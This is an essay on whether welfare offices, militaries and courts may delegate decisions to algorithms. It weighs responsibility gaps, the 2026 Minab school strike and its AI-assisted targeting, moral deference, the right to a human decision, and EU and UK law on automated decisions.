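The disputes over Amsterdam's welfare program and England's exam grades were partly about whether the algorithms did better than people. Suppose a benefits office had a system that made fewer mistakes than its officials for every group of claimants, even after appeals, and everyone agreed on what counts as a mistake. Some critics would still object. They might say that nobody answers for the mistakes the system does make, or that a claimant has a right to a decision from another person. Some of these objections, if correct, would rule the system out, while others would only give the office a reason to run it differently.

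### Who answers for the harm

When an ordinary machine injures someone, people usually blame whoever designed, owned or operated it, because those people controlled what it did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning no longer works for machines that learn from experience. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the choice. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) presents Matthias's argument as a dilemma. People can use learning machines and accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what the machines do, or they can reject the machines and lose their benefits.

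The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. If an autonomous weapon bombs surrendering enemy soldiers, the programmers can say they warned the army that it might act unpredictably, and the commander can say she ordered no such attack. Punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. If he is right, it would be wrong to use the robots Arkin hopes for even if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

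A common reply is that people are responsible for the risks they choose to take. Danaher notes that some philosophers compare machines to trained animals, whose owners are responsible for what the animals do. Although the commander did not choose the bombing, she chose to send out a weapon that might attack the wrong people. If she knew it had done badly in tests, she is to blame, much as she would be for sending out a soldier she knew to be violent.

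It is harder to blame a commander who had good evidence that the weapon was safe. But when a careful surgeon's patient dies of a rare complication, nobody is to blame, and few people conclude that hospitals should stop operating. Daniel Tigard, whose view Danaher describes, denies that such cases leave a responsibility gap. If no person is at fault, and a machine cannot sensibly be blamed, then it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

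### The strike on a school in Minab

A recent case shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility even when people make the decisions. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the UN's experts found "reasonable grounds" to believe this strike and one other were war crimes. In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

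American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that the system combines radar signals, satellite images and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield, and proposes which unit should strike a target and how. It can also suggest targets. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the forces using it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

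In the days after the strike, critics blamed AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who blamed people instead. They thought the military had probably put the compound on a target list long before the war, and that analysts had then failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, or to record public information about the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that one analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the intelligence systems were not connected to one another.

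EconoTimes cites an October Bloomberg report whose sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. These accounts are consistent if people left an error in the records, Maven passed it on, and other people approved the strike. None of them describes a machine choosing the target alone. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Anthropic's Claude apparently played no decisive part in the choice. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a person made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry.

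Minab is therefore not a clear example of the gap Matthias described. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving cars that lists five kinds of responsibility gap, and most of them can arise without an autonomous machine.

| Gap | What is missing | In Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to explain publicly what happened | The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October |
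| Culpability | Someone to blame | Many people contributed, perhaps none of them knowingly |
| Compensation | Someone to pay for the harm | The US government could pay, whoever made the mistake |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent the harm | Specialists in civilian harm reportedly did not assess the site |
| Virtue | People willing to take responsibility for what the machine does | Some staff reportedly trusted its recommendations too much |

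The most likely injustice here is that a junior reviewer takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Senior people decide on staffing and on how fast the military strikes. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts, and Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

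The pace alone does not prove that reviewers were careless. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but 100 people sharing the work would have nearly two and a half hours for each. It is also unclear whether less automation would have saved the school. Albergotti thinks AI would probably have caught the error by comparing old and new satellite images. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since expanded its use of AI to check intelligence. Using AI to find mistakes and using it to speed up attacks are separate decisions, and commanders can be held responsible for each.

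### Tragic choices

Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome in tragic choices, where two obligations conflict and the unmet one still has force. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, may have good reasons to save the younger one, but she still has a duty to the other. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts, unlike giving up a false belief, leave something to regret. Williams compared this regret to that of someone who chooses one of two holidays and may enjoy it but still wish they had taken the other.

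A consequentialist might say that the doctor has nothing to regret if the younger patient would gain more. Danaher replies that his argument does not depend on whether this is true. The doctor will carry the burden as long as the conflict seems real to her or she is unsure whether it is.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that there was no conflict, which is comfortable but dishonest. They can accept responsibility, which develops their character but may bring guilt and unfair blame for a choice that had no right answer. Or they can hand the choice to somebody else, who bears the distress for them. Social media companies, for instance, pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Today's machines do not seem to feel distress, so handing them a tragic choice could relieve one person without burdening another.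 But the relief lasts only if nobody traces the outcome back to the person who handed the choice over, so Danaher thinks we should sometimes accept that nobody is responsible for what the machine decides.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that people can shed responsibility this way. He thinks hospital managers who let a program divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who cannot agree on how to share a field. They can sensibly ask an arbitrator to decide, and then neither of them is to blame for where the boundary goes. He adds that people should be slow to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whether or not a machine was involved.

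Organisations could also misuse the argument for delegation. Danaher discusses Facebook, which made money from advertising but pointed to the complexity of its recommendation system when people held it responsible for antisemitic advertisements. He argues that before an organisation delegates a choice, it should show openly that the choice really is tragic and that delegation is worth the loss of human agency. Social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm without anyone having to prove fault.

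The comparison with the farmers is incomplete because both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, whereas a patient who loses a ventilator may never have agreed to the program. Danaher also suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because a transparent one forces people to face the trade-offs. That would help the doctor but harm the patient, who could not find out why he lost the ventilator.

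Britain's liver scheme relieves surgeons of much of the burden of choosing between patients without leaving a gap in responsibility. A surgeon does not have to choose between two people on her ward. A committee chose the formula for allocating livers before it knew which patients would lose, and it can defend that choice in public.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons in 2015, partly because they thought no list of rules could capture moral judgment. They held that moral judgment needs abilities, such as moral imagination, that robots cannot have. This argument is less persuasive against language models, which learn from examples and often identify what matters in a written case well.

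The other argument from Purves and his colleagues applies even if a machine chooses as well as people do, or better. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He attacks only people whom soldiers are allowed to attack, so his results are as good as a decent soldier's. Most people would still find it disturbing to send him. An autonomous weapon does not hate anyone, but like the racist, it does not act for moral reasons. They conclude that its decisions are therefore morally deficient in at least one respect.

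Part of the worry about the racist soldier is that he may murder someone when nobody is watching. If we are certain that he never will, the objection to sending him is weaker. Motives matter even less for a benefits official who approves valid claims only because she wants a promotion. Her claimants get the money they are owed and have little to complain about, and they would be foolish to prefer a kind official who was wrong twice as often.

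The argument also counts against obedient officials. A clerk who applies every rule because it is a rule, without thinking about the claimant, is not responding to the moral reasons either. If her decisions can still be permissible, so can those of a machine that has no motives.

The clerk still differs from the machine because the clerk can refuse. Susienka cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society, every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to obey it. One of her examples is people who broke the American law that required them to return escaped slaves. When a government acts through thousands of officials, each of them has a chance to refuse a monstrous order. If it replaces them with one system, whoever controls that system can remove all those chances at once. Language models do sometimes refuse requests, but their developers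 largely determine when.

Human officials can refuse terrible orders, but they often obey them, so this protection is unreliable. It also lets officials refuse for bad reasons, as when a clerk will not pay claimants of another race. The possibility of refusal matters most in armies and police forces, where an order can be a crime, and much less in a system that ranks patients by a published formula.

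### Practical wisdom and moral deference

Even a perfectly fair machine could harm the people who hand decisions over to it. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026) describes an argument by the philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who draw on Aristotle. Aristotle thought that people live well by using reason well, and that this includes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire this ability by practising it. If machines take over decisions about whom to hire or how to share resources, people lose both the practice and part of what makes a human life good.

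The philosopher Alison Hills makes a related argument against deferring to others on moral questions. She points out that someone who accepts an expert's word that an act is wrong may have a true belief without understanding why it is true. An official who defers to a program in this way could not explain the decision to a claimant, and might not recognise a similar wrong in a case the program did not cover.

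David Enoch defends moral deference. If you know that an adviser is more reliable than you are on a moral question, and other people will suffer if you get it wrong, he argues, then insisting on your own judgment exposes them to greater risk for the sake of your own understanding. This is a strong reply to anyone who would keep officials in charge for the officials' own good, because a claimant should not lose her rent so that an official can become wiser.

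Obedient officials also get little practice in moral judgment. A clerk who has followed a manual for 20 years may be no wiser than one who has followed a program. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument therefore applies mainly to jobs that still call for judgment.

Yang is less worried than they are. He accepts that an advanced machine might one day control its own actions in the way Aristotle required for responsibility. But he thinks it would lack the emotions that people need to perceive what matters morally, such as pain at someone's suffering. He concludes that it could not be responsible, so people could not pass responsibility to it and would have a reason to keep thinking for themselves.

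People may not keep thinking just because they have a reason to. Danaher cites many studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation to save effort, and the reports about Minab describe something similar. People's skills also benefit others, because staff who have forgotten how to assess a claim may not notice when their system goes wrong.

An office could keep some of that skill by having officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. Suppose it handles 1,000 claims, and the system is wrong 5 percent of the time and officials 10 percent. If officials decide 50 of the claims, they should make about 5 mistakes, compared with 2.5 for the system. Those few extra mistakes are worth accepting to keep staff trained and the human baseline up to date, and the office could reduce them by checking every case in which the official and the system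 disagree.

### Being judged as an individual

Susienka argues that a person facing a life-changing decision deserves a judgment about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in a few ways. The computer scientist Reuben Binns similarly thinks that what he calls individual justice requires human judgment. Individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, whereas algorithms generalise from other cases. A person can respond to a fact that no designer thought of, such as that a claimant missed an appointment because she was caring for a dying neighbour.

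People generalise too. A judge who thinks that young men without jobs tend to miss court is relying on other cases, perhaps only the ones he remembers. An official who applies a fixed income limit also ignores most of a claimant's individual circumstances. Susienka goes too far when she says that probability gives us no information about any individual case. A patient deciding whether to have an operation should consider that it kills 5 percent of people like him.

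The objection is much stronger when a decision involves accusing someone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers pick a spectator at random and sue him. There is a 50.1 percent chance that he did not pay, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than false. But it seems wrong to make him pay when the same evidence counts against everyone there, including the 499 who bought tickets.

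Raising the percentage does not solve the problem. If only 10 people had paid, the organisers would be right about 99 percent of the spectators, but they would still have no evidence about this spectator. Similarly, a welfare office should not find that a claimant lied just because most people with her profile lied, even if this method made fewer mistakes than its officials. The office needs evidence about her, such as a bank record. An official who relied only on the profile would wrong her in the same way.

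Predictions about who will benefit are different, because a hospital can't look up how long each of two patients would live with a new liver. It has to estimate this from what happened to similar patients. The two patients can still ask the hospital to use all the relevant facts and to let a doctor point out something the formula missed. Binns recognises that this discretion can conflict with consistency, because two officials may respond differently to the same unusual fact.

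### The right to a human decision

Susienka thinks that even a correct and fully individual decision can lack what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", the respect that people are owed simply as moral agents. When a court sends someone to prison for life, she argues, another person should "bear the moral weight" of the decision by endorsing the judgment as their own, understanding what it means for this defendant's life, and communicating it. An AI system could reach the same verdict but could not do this. She thinks the duty is especially clear for judges and doctors, who already have a relationship with the people they decide about.

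Many human decisions fail this test. A judge who gets through 40 defendants in a morning without looking up is not bearing much moral weight, and an official who says the rules leave her no choice may be refusing to bear any. Susienka can reply that these people could do better, while a machine cannot. That is a good reason to reform courts, but a defendant who has to choose between such a judge and a machine today may get little recognition from either.

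Susienka doubts the compromise in which a system proposes a decision and a person endorses it, because people under pressure to save time will rarely overrule the system. She concedes that a society might decide that AI is the best option overall for some decisions, as long as it admits what it is losing. She also would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, which someone might prefer after years of biased treatment by human judges. People may therefore be permitted to hand over some decisions because humans are fallible, but in her view they are not obliged to.

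The second concession suggests that the right to a human decision belongs to the person affected, who can give it up. Suppose the benefits office lets each of its 1,000 claimants choose, and 200 choose an official. With the same error rates as before, the system makes 40 mistakes on its 800 claims and officials make 20 on their 200. The total is 60 mistakes, compared with 50 if the system decided every claim, but the people who bear the extra risk have chosen it. This does not work for liver transplants, because if one patient could ask for a surgeon's judgment instead of the score, another might lose the organ.

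The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. His 2020 article examines four possible justifications, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and concludes that none of them supports one. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A claimant who mainly wants her money would probably prefer Huq's right, but someone facing prison might reasonably want both.

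### Legitimacy and explanation

Making good decisions does not give anyone the right to decide. Seth Lazar has argued that people who hold power over others have to justify three things: what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who hold it. A low error rate helps only with the first. He adds that members of the community must be able to tell whether someone is using power legitimately. Officials who decide with the help of a computer therefore have a duty to explain their decisions, including the computer's role, to the public as well as to the person affected.

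This duty conflicts with Danaher's suggestion that opacity can be a virtue. The two views may suit different cases. A family facing a painful private decision can flip a coin or use an opaque program if everyone agrees to it. A public hospital acts on behalf of people who have not agreed to such a method, so it owes them reasons.

Lazar's argument does not require a human to make each decision. A legislature can authorise a formula for benefits, just as it can authorise a lottery for choosing jurors. The argument is a more serious problem for language models. If thousands of public offices relied on one company's model, the company's training choices would affect decisions across the country, although no voter had given it that power. An obedient official does not raise this problem in the same way, because her instructions come from a government that voters can remove.

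### What a hearing and an explanation add

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which Americans rated the fairness of legal proceedings. They varied whether the judge was a person or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI. Giving people a hearing before the AI and making its decisions easier to interpret reduced this gap and could perhaps eliminate it.

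Surprisingly, the gap seemed to depend more on beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be than on whether the judge would understand the party's point of view. If so, many people object to AI judges partly because they expect them to be less accurate and thorough, and good evidence could change that expectation. Susienka's objection would remain, since she assumes that the verdicts are the same.

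A court with a human judge can also offer a hearing and a clear explanation. An AI court that offers both may look fair compared with a rushed human court that offers neither, but a human court that offered both might still look fairer than the AI court.

These ratings measure social acceptance. A hearing can make a decision more acceptable only if it can change the result. If a claimant explains that her income was unusually high for one month, but the system cannot use that information, the hearing only makes her feel better. An office could test whether hearings change results by running the system with and without claimants' statements and counting how many decisions differ.

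### What the law requires

European law contains a limited right against automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

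In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the large loophole that the word "alone" seemed to leave. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. After a woman failed to get a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Organisations therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The ruling also raises the question of whether Article 22 could apply to tools like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which helped to determine who would be investigated but left the investigation to a caseworker.

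The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but loosened the one on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make these decisions in many more situations, provided they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or race. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a token signature should not be enough to avoid the rules.

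In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new wording would set out when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The amendment could not take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments had agreed on a text.

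Neither the existing rules nor the proposed ones guarantee that human involvement will help. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, published a review of 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are usually unable to do what these policies expect. They accept bad recommendations and reject good ones, as most of the judges who overruled bail scores did. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and by shifting the blame from the people who chose it to the person who is supposed to supervise it.

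Minab seems to fit his argument. If Petraeus is right, a person made the final decision, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike. It might have helped if that person had been able to see the analyst's note, or if the specialists had assessed the site.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. They would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and decide whether to approve the system. This would do more for legitimacy than having a person sign off on each decision, because the public could reject the whole system. But it would be slow, and officials might write their justifications as carelessly as some reviewers approve recommendations.

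### Which objections forbid delegation

Some of these objections require more than others of an organisation whose system decides better. The table sorts them by what they usually justify.

| Objection | What it usually justifies |
|---|---|
| Nobody with authority approved the system, or nobody can explain how it is used | Forbidding it until this changes |
| The system finds people guilty because of what similar people did | Forbidding decisions on that evidence alone |
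| Nobody answers for mistakes | Safeguards: a named official, published inquiries, and a compensation fund |
| Nobody listens to the person or gives reasons | Safeguards: a hearing that can change the result, and an explanation |
| No person bears the moral weight | A safeguard where possible: a human decision on request |
| No official can refuse a monstrous order | Safeguards for most offices, and perhaps a ban for some uses of force |
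| The machine does not act for moral reasons | A cost to weigh |
| People lose practical wisdom | A cost to weigh, which regular practice can reduce |

Some of the philosophers would sort these objections differently. Sparrow would forbid autonomous weapons because of the responsibility gap. That is reasonable if no commander would accept responsibility for what the weapons do, but an army could require a commander to accept it before using them. Susienka might forbid an AI from passing a life sentence on a defendant who wanted a human judge. Few cases are that serious, so a court could give each one a judge's full attention. There is therefore a good argument for making a human judge an absolute right in these cases, even if the judge would be slightly less accurate.

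If an organisation cannot provide a safeguard, that can also be a reason to forbid the system. An office that cannot explain its decisions to claimants, or has nobody available to hear them, should not use the system for decisions that could make them lose their homes. The same applies to an office whose exhausted officials give no reasons, although closing it might leave everyone without money.

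The drawbacks of replacing officials matter most when the system is only slightly better. If it would wrongly refuse 49 people a year and officials would wrongly refuse 50, the office could reasonably keep its officials to preserve their skill and judgment. If the system would wrongly refuse only 5, the office would have to explain to the other 45 people why preserving that skill and judgment mattered more than their rent.
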